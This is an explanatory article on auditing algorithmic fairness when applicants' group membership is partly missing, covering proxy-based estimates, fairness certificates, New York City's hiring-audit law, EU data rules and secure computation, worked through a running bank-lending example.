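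The other approach is to train a classifier on the known-group records. A bank's missing answers don't affect BISG, which uses outside data, although the census has errors, such as undercounting minorities. They can bias a classifier, because it is trained only on applicants whose group is known. In the running example, 80% of online applicants belong to group a, but only 74.7% of those with a known group do. A classifier that uses only the channel will therefore give online applicants a 74.7% probability of belonging to group a. Testing it on other known-group records won't reveal the error, because they went through the same selection.

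Selecting only records with a known attribute does no harm if missingness is ignorable and the classifier correctly uses all the recorded data, which is why the regression estimator works. If the bank never stored the channel, the classifier fails as the earlier corrections did.

### When weighted guesses give the right gap

Analysts often weight people by their predicted probabilities, as the regression estimator does. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derive the error of this method when the probabilities themselves are correct. Write Z for the information behind the guess, such as surname and address. In a large sample, the error in group a's approval rate is

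−E[Cov(h, 1(A = a) | Z)] / P(A = a)

The covariance measures how much approval and membership in group a vary together among people with the same Z. If the two are unrelated at every value of Z, the error is zero.

Suppose the bank has no individual answers but knows each channel's true group shares, so it gives every online applicant an 80% chance of belonging to group a and every branch applicant a 20% chance. It approves 2,050 people online and 2,950 at branches, so it estimates 0.8 × 2,050 + 0.2 × 2,950 = 2,230 approvals among group a's 5,000 applicants, or 44.6%. The estimated rate for group b is 55.4%. The estimated gap is therefore 10.8 points, but the true gap is 30 points.

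The formula accounts for the whole error. Online, 28% of applicants are approved members of group a. If approval and group were unrelated among online applicants, the figure would be 0.41 × 0.8 = 32.8%, so the covariance is −0.048. The covariance at branches is the same. Dividing it by group a's share of one half and reversing the sign gives an error of +9.6 points, which is the difference between 44.6% and 35%.

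A more accurate guess of applicants' groups can give a worse estimate of the gap. Guessing group from the channel is right for 80% of applicants, while guessing it from the decision is right for only 65%. Yet weighting by the true group shares among approved and refused applicants would give the gap exactly, 30 points. Nobody could know those shares without already knowing the gap. The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether Z captures the connection between group and decision. Chen and colleagues note that it does if Z includes everything the model uses. However, census tables don't show who has a savings account at this bank, and the bank's own records of group membership are a selected sample.

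The bank can do better by keeping the 5,460 answers it has and guessing only for the rest. Each channel has 2,270 applicants whose group is unknown, and 1,960 of those online and 310 of those at branches belong to group a. Weighting by those shares gives a gap of 27 points.

Some analysts assign each person to the more likely group instead of weighting. The table compares the two methods on the running example and on two invented lenders from Chen and colleagues. For both lenders, group a makes up 70% of a rich neighbourhood and 30% of a poor one, and the analyst guesses each person's group from their neighbourhood.

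| | True gap | Assigning the likelier group | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender approves everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Lender favours the rich area, but also favours group b within each area | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Running example, guessing from the channel | 30 points | 18 points | 10.8 points |

Group a is ahead in the first two rows and group b in the third. Weighting understates the gap when the group that is ahead overall is also ahead among people with the same Z, and overstates it when that group is behind among them.

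Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications, using neighbourhood to guess race. Assigning groups overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the certainty required to assign a group from 50% to 90% left 63% of applicants unclassified and tended to increase the overstatement.

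### The opposite assumption

Instead of the condition behind weighting, McCartan and colleagues assume that surname gives no further information about the outcome once we know a person's race, location and other recorded characteristics. They can then infer differences in outcome between races from differences between surnames.

The bank's channel can serve the same purpose as the surname, because within each group the same share of online and branch applicants have a savings account. Group a's share of applicants is 60 points higher online than at branches, and the approval rate is 18 points lower. If only the group mix causes that difference in approval, the two groups' approval rates must differ by 18/0.6 = 30 points, which is the true gap.

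Weighting assumes that the bank approves 41% of each group online and 59% of each group at branches. The alternative estimate assumes that it approves 35% of group a and 65% of group b in both channels. Both assumptions match the total approval rate in each channel, so a lender that doesn't know each applicant's group cannot tell which is right.

Kallus and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Separate datasets on decisions and groups determine the gap only under conditions the paper calls "unrealistically strong". Otherwise, any single estimate depends on an added assumption. Both 10.8 and 30 points lie within the bank's range of −22 to 58.

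### The case for weak proxies

*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) argues that an auditor should prefer inaccurate guesses of the missing attribute, because accurate ones reveal private information about people who may not have consented. It adds that abandoning proxies would make it impossible to study fairness on a large scale, and proposes using several weak proxies and correcting for their errors.

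The correction needs three proxies that are better than chance and whose errors are independent among people in the same group. If each proxy gives a yes-or-no answer, the three answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven free numbers. This is enough to solve for the seven unknowns, which are the size of one group and two error rates for each proxy. The auditor solves for these separately among approved and refused people, then uses the results to calculate the true approval rates.

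Zhu and colleagues tried inferring race in data about criminal defendants, using three classifiers that guess it from names and are right 69% of the time on average. The true demographic parity gap was about 0.2 on their scale. Across seven models, estimating the gap directly from the guesses gave an error of 41% to 51% of its true value, and weighting gave 58% to 67%. The better of their two corrections reduced the error to between 11% and 31% of the true value.

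The weak point is the assumption that the classifiers' errors are independent. All three use the person's name, so a name that causes an error in one may well cause errors in the others. Zhu and colleagues recommend proxies trained on different data. Correction can also increase the error when the proxy is already fairly good. In one test on face photographs, the proxy was right 82% of the time. The correction that had worked best on the defendants raised the error from 7% to 21%, although the other version lowered it to 5%.

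*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that adjusting for expected errors in the inferred attributes also made it easier for auditors to detect when an advertising system was showing ads unequally to different groups.

### Comparisons with better data on race

Voter records in North Carolina include self-reported race, so researchers can use them to check proxies for race. McCartan and colleagues used a million of these records to estimate the gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters. The race to which BISG gave the highest probability was correct for 79.6% of voters.

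| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 points |
| Weighting by BISG probabilities | 24.1 points |
| Assigning the most likely race | 32.5 points |
| Using surnames as McCartan and colleagues propose | 48.5 points |

The last method removes most of the error, but the remaining error of 6 points would still exceed a 5-point audit tolerance. Its assumption seems reasonable here, since accounting for broad types of surname changed the estimated registration rates by only about 1 point on average, but it would fail for a lender that discriminated by name.

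In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) found an error in the other direction. They linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters to the average car insurance premiums for their age, sex and ZIP code, then predicted each voter's race from first name, surname and address. Of the voters who described themselves as Black, the method labelled 65% as Black and 32% as white.

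Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by self-reported race and $3.42 higher by predicted race. Misclassifying voters' race would by itself have shrunk the gap to $1.71, but the gap grew because both the errors and the premiums were related to where people lived. Adjusting for age, sex and local economic conditions reduced the gaps to $1.74 by self-reported race and $2.27 by predicted race, so the predictions still overstated the gap.

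For small-business loans, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, compared BISG with race as judged from applicants' photographs. Lenders' approval rate was higher for non-Black applicants than for Black applicants, by 1.3 percentage points using BISG and 2.3 points using the photographs. Photographs are not self-reports, but in a separate set of loans, race judged from photographs had a correlation of 0.87 with self-reported race, compared with 0.52 for BISG.

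### Training on inferred groups

A lender that knows regulators use BISG can reduce its measured racial gap by approving more non-Black applicants whom BISG labels as Black. Greenwald and colleagues consider their results consistent with this behaviour. Training a model with a penalty on the inferred gap can have the same effect, even if no one intends to deceive.

Suppose that, in training, the bank penalises the gap it estimates by weighting applicants by the true group shares in their channel. That estimate is zero whenever the model approves equal shares of online and branch applicants. The model could do this by approving everyone with a savings account and a random 900 of the 2,950 online applicants without one, for an approval rate of 59% in both channels. The true approval rates would be 50.9% in group a and 67.1% in group b. Training would have reduced the true gap from 30 points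 to 16, but a certificate based on the proxy would list it as zero.

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves a similar result for a model trained with each person's most likely group. Demographic parity between the predicted groups does not, in general, imply demographic parity between the true groups.

Imperfect guesses can still make a model fairer. In *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, Wang and Singh (2025) tested six training and adjustment methods. One task was to predict the party of 736 politicians from their tweets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They measured fairness by dividing the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates by the higher. The ratio was 0.52 with no adjustment and 0.733 with the best method using inferred gender, both below the 0.8 needed to satisfy the four-fifths rule,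 while the best method using true gender reached 0.939.

Wang and Singh recommend inferring a two-group attribute only if the inference is at least 75% accurate. That threshold may be useful for deciding whether to try training on inferred groups, but meeting it isn't enough to certify that a model is invariant. Group can be inferred from the bank's channel with 80% accuracy, yet weighting by channel still misses almost two-thirds of the gap. Wang and Singh's simulations flipped labels at random, sometimes at different rates for each group, so they don't show what happens when errors also depend on the decision.

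### Methods that use no group data

Some methods avoid guessing groups and train the model to do better on the records it predicts worst. The most common is *distributionally robust optimisation*. If the average loss (a measure of how bad a prediction is) among the worst-predicted 20% of records is at most some limit, then so is the average loss in any group that makes up at least 20% of the population, because no group of that size can have a higher average loss than the worst 20%.

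The guarantee covers people whose group is unknown, whatever the reason for the missing data, but it can be very weak. The bank's account-only rule makes the wrong decision for 30% of applicants, so the worst 20% are all errors. The guaranteed upper limit on each group's error rate is then 100%, while the actual rates are 33% in group a and 27% in group b. Methods that use graded losses can give more informative limits.

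A model can also meet a limit on the worst loss without being invariant. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 50 in each would repay. A model refuses 10 repayers in group a, approves 10 defaulters in group b, and makes no other mistakes. Both groups have a 10% error rate, but the model approves 40% of group a and 60% of group b, which violates demographic parity. It also violates equalized odds, since it approves 80% of repayers in group a and 100% in group b.

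An auditor can bound the equalized odds gap by applying the guarantee separately to repayers and defaulters. If the model wrongly refuses at most 5% of the repayers in any large group, two such groups' true positive rates can differ by at most 5 points. This works only for a model that is nearly always right. It gives no bound for demographic parity, which even a perfect predictor can violate.

It is also hard to find the people who need protection. One method, *adversarially reweighted learning*, gives more weight to the kinds of record with high losses, on the assumption that these tend to belong to disadvantaged groups. Wang and colleagues warn that the worst-predicted records may simply be misclassified cases, and that concentrating on them can make a model very sensitive to outliers. At the bank, the highest losses would be for defaulters with savings accounts and repayers without them,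 and both groups defined by the sensitive attribute contain many of each.

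## What should an audit report when group data is incomplete?

An audit should report which people its result covers and how many of them have no known group. It should also report what the auditor assumes about those people and how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the result. Formal fairness certificates do not include this information, and New York City's law on auditing hiring software requires only a small part of it.

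### What a formal certificate covers

Developers sometimes share a representation h with other organisations, which train their own models on it. The developer can't check those models in advance, so researchers have designed certificates that cover all of them at once. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) certifies with 95% confidence that no yes-or-no model built on h has a demographic parity gap above a stated limit.

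Their argument uses the adversary that guesses a person's group from h. At the bank, the best adversary is right about 65% of each group. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy in the two groups, is therefore 65%, and 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30, which is the model's gap. Any model's decisions can serve as guesses in this way, so

gap of any model built on h ≤ 2 × (balanced accuracy of the best adversary) − 1

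If h is a vector from a neural network, an auditor can't be sure they have found the best adversary. FARE avoids this problem by allowing h only a limited number of values. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same h. In each cell, the best adversary guesses the group that has the larger fraction of its members there, so an auditor can find the best adversary by counting the members of each group in each cell.

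Counts from a sample are uncertain, so the method calculates three upper limits, each from a different part of the data. The first is on the weights that adjust for the groups' sizes, the second on the adversary's weighted accuracy in every cell, and the third on the average over all the cells. These limits have at most a 0.5%, 4% and 0.5% chance of failing, respectively, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%.

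In a test on health data with age as the sensitive attribute, one model had a measured gap of 26.2 points, below the certified limit of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other models on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all 24 stayed below the limit.

The bank's h is a single bit, so it already has just two cells. If the auditor splits the 5,460 known-group records into three equal parts, each as balanced as the whole, the procedure certifies a gap of at most 15.5 points, although the true gap is 30 points. With a hundred times as many applicants, the certified limit would fall to 1.4 points.

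The proof is still correct. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution that the certificate describes, but it requires records drawn independently from that distribution. The bank's records come from the distribution of people with O = 1 instead. Jovanović and colleagues also tested their method with missing data, but they deleted feature values, not group labels.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that lets the user choose both the limit and the confidence level. FRG trains a representation and an adversary on one part of the data, then uses another part to measure how differently the adversary treats the two groups. If the upper confidence bound on that difference is below the user's limit, FRG returns the representation. Otherwise it returns "No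 Solution Found". It doesn't try a second candidate on the same test data, because repeated attempts would eventually produce a pass by luck.

Across three datasets, FRG kept the gap within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended. FARE did too, but its certified limits were often several times larger than the researchers wanted. FRG's guarantee assumes that the best adversary has been found, but in practice a trained adversary only approximates it. The guarantee also assumes that all records come from the same distribution. Luo and colleagues leave changes in the distribution of features or sensitive attributes to future work. At the bank, FRG could therefore pass the account-only rule at any limit that the sample size supports.

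*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) extends certificates to every distribution within a chosen distance of the sampled one. A large enough distance could cover selection. At the bank, the distance would have to allow for different decisions for 15% of the known-group applicants, since each group's measured approval rate is off by 15 points. The paper sets the distance according to the sample size, to allow for sampling error, but the distance needed for selection doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The bank can't learn that distance from its records, so choosing it requires an assumption about the missing groups.

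Reweighting the records by their features isn't a general solution either. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies AI systems that decline to answer when they are unsure, limits all its formal guarantees to the distribution used for certification. When its experiments changed how outcomes depended on features but not the distribution of the features, the features gave no information about how to correct for the change. A bank that never stored the application channel is in a similar position, because its approval rate is one half both for applicants whose group is known and for those whose group is unknown.

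### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

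The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* sets out the required calculations. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share selected in each sex category, each race or ethnicity category, and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest one to get the category's *impact ratio*. The auditor leaves out people whose category is unknown and only has to report how many there are. The official measure is therefore a check on known groups. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) explains that the city added the requirement to report this count after public comments on a draft.

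Auditors have to disclose more about very small categories than about the unknown category. They may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must then publish its size and selection rate. They need only publish the size of the unknown category, which can be far larger. Without the unknown category's selection rate, readers can't calculate the tightest possible bounds.

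The rule's own example shows how much a small unknown category can matter. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84, and a note adds that 250 people had an unknown sex or race. If just 22 of those 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would drop below 0.8 and fail the four-fifths rule. (The law itself sets no minimum ratio.)

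If the bank's model were a hiring tool, its published summary would report a selection rate of 50% for both groups and an impact ratio of 1.00, with a note about 4,540 people whose group is unknown. The true ratio is 0.54. Adding the selection rate for the unknown category wouldn't reveal the disparity, since that rate is also 50%.

The rule also lets auditors pool data from several employers. The pooled selection rates can be wrong in the same way as the bank's approval rates, with the employer in place of the application channel. This can happen if some employers record group membership mostly for people the tool selects, others record it mostly for people it rejects, and the groups tend to apply to different employers.

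For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Of these, 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants, and several had far more applicants with missing data than with known groups. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when group data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

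They then calculated how low each impact ratio could be if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group and the tool had rejected them all. On that assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants instead had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

The first assumption is implausible, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, but the second can be too optimistic. Their method changes one group's selection rate and holds the others fixed. For the bank, under the second assumption, it gives a lowest possible ratio of 0.55, slightly above the true ratio of 0.54. The assumption about the mix of groups is correct for the bank, but the method also holds group b's rate fixed at the wrong value.

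The city has done little to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Stricter enforcement should make published audits more complete, but the bank's impact ratio of 1.00 would still comply.

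### Limits on collecting group data in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. He and colleagues explain that this exception covers only the data used to train, validate and test a system. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, but it doesn't explicitly permit them to use sensitive data to do so.

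The EU amended the Act in 2026. The original proposal also allowed organisations that deploy AI systems to use sensitive data to correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk. He and colleagues, who examined the proposal during the negotiations, note that it still covered only training, validation and test data. If the adopted text kept that limit, anyone who wants ethnicity data about a live system's decisions has to rely on data protection law, where He and colleagues see explicit consent as the only realistic basis for using it.

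An employer usually can't rely on a candidate's consent, because the candidate may fear the consequences of refusing. An independent organisation has a better chance of getting valid consent, but people must still be free to decline. Auditors of live decisions in Europe should therefore expect some group data to be missing, even if the developer's test set was complete.

US mortgage lenders have to report applicants' race, but lenders are not allowed to collect it for credit cards, car loans or student loans. An auditor of those products has no known-group records to correct and can only combine the lender's decisions with outside statistics.

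### Collecting answers without exposing them

*Multi-party computation* lets two organisations calculate a result from data that neither of them can read. He et al. worked with a large European job platform to design such a protocol for hiring. An independent third party asks candidates for their group only after they know the result of their application, so that they feel less pressure to answer.

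The third party codes each answer as a number, adds a random number to it, and sends the sum to the platform. It keeps the negative of the random number and deletes the original answer. For example, if the code for a group is 1 and the random number is 57, the platform holds 58 and the third party holds −57. Neither number reveals the group by itself, but the secure calculation can combine them to count selections by group without showing either organisation the individual answers. People who decline get a dummy code of −1, which the third party splits in the same way, so the platform can't tell who answered. All this assumes that the two organisations follow the protocol and don't secretly share their numbers.

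The platform ran the calculation on 1,778,532 applications in about 46 minutes. It used ages and genders that candidates had already volunteered, and it simulated the third party itself. The trial shows that the method is fast enough, but it did not test how many candidates would give their ethnicity to a real third party.

In a separate test on synthetic data, the secure results differed from ordinary calculations by about one part in a billion. But the protocol removes the dummy codes before it calculates group rates, so this precision applies only to the known-group check. At the bank, it would report the same false tie at 50%, and the confidence interval that He and colleagues suggest would put a margin of only 1.9 points around each rate.

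He and colleagues recommend correcting for selective answers, but their protocol makes this harder because it asks people after the decision. Although this timing improves consent, it also lets the decision affect who answers, as at the bank. They describe the effect of hiring outcomes on people's willingness to answer as an open question. Asking everyone in the same way, whatever the result, should help, although rejected candidates may still be less willing to reply.

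Hiding who answered also prevents the platform from estimating recording probabilities by itself. The secure calculation could estimate them instead, because it already has to separate real answers from dummy codes. It could count the real answers for each combination of decision and application channel, and release only the totals.

### A reporting template

Tomar's benchmark study proposes nine items that audits with incomplete group data should disclose, mainly so that readers can tell the effect of missing labels from ordinary variation between runs. The template below is meant only to show whether a result for known-group records also holds for the other records. The table fills it in for the bank's account-only rule, first assuming the bank stored the application channel and then assuming it didn't. A positive gap means group b is ahead, and the auditor tolerates gaps of up to 5 points.

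| Item | Channel stored | Channel not stored |
|---|---|---|
| Population covered | All 10,000 applicants | All 10,000 applicants |
| Group unknown | 4,540 (45.4%), of whom 50% were approved | 4,540 (45.4%), of whom 50% were approved |
| Recording rates | Approved: 90% online, 30% at branches. Refused: 30% online, 90% at branches | Approved: 54.6%. Refused: 54.6% |
| Gap in known-group records | 0 points (−2.7 to 2.7) | 0 points (−2.7 to 2.7) |
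| Assumption | Both groups answer equally often among people with the same decision and channel | Both groups answer equally often among people with the same decision |
| Corrected gap | 30 points (27.3 to 32.7) | 0 points (−2.7 to 2.7) |
| Possible gap without the assumption | −45.4 to 45.4 points | −45.4 to 45.4 points |
| Selection odds ratio implied by the assumption | 3.45 | 1 |
| Selection odds ratio that would overturn the result | Between 0.82 and 1.22 | Below 0.82 or above 1.22 |
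| What the auditor may claim | The model fails, if the assumption holds | There is no gap among known-group applicants. The gap among all applicants is unknown |

The two columns have the same known-group result but lead to different conclusions. With the channel, the estimated selection odds ratio is far above the 1.22 at which the true gap would be within the tolerance. Without the channel, the auditor can't rule out a ratio slightly above 1.22, so the bank can't have a certificate for all its applicants. (These thresholds assume that the groups are equally large and that the bank approves half of all applicants.)

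Auditors are more likely to get recording rates wrong than any other item. They need to report a rate for each combination of the decision and anything that affected how, when or by whom people were asked, such as the channel, the loan officer or the employer. If the bank didn't store the channel, the auditor should at least describe the forms, so that readers can judge the assumption in the right-hand column.

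Better information can replace the assumption. In the left-hand column, knowing the true group shares for each channel would narrow the range of possible gaps enough for an auditor to fail the model, regardless of why people answered. In the right-hand column, the random follow-up described earlier would give an estimate close to the true gap, instead of the corrected gap of zero.

An audit of equalized odds needs to report the rows on recording, gaps and odds ratios separately for repayers and defaulters. It should treat accuracy figures for each group with the same care. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) explains that a model's average performance generally differs between a selected population and the full one, even when its predictions are still the best possible for each kind of person.

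The bank should fill in the template again whenever it changes the model, even if its forms stay the same.
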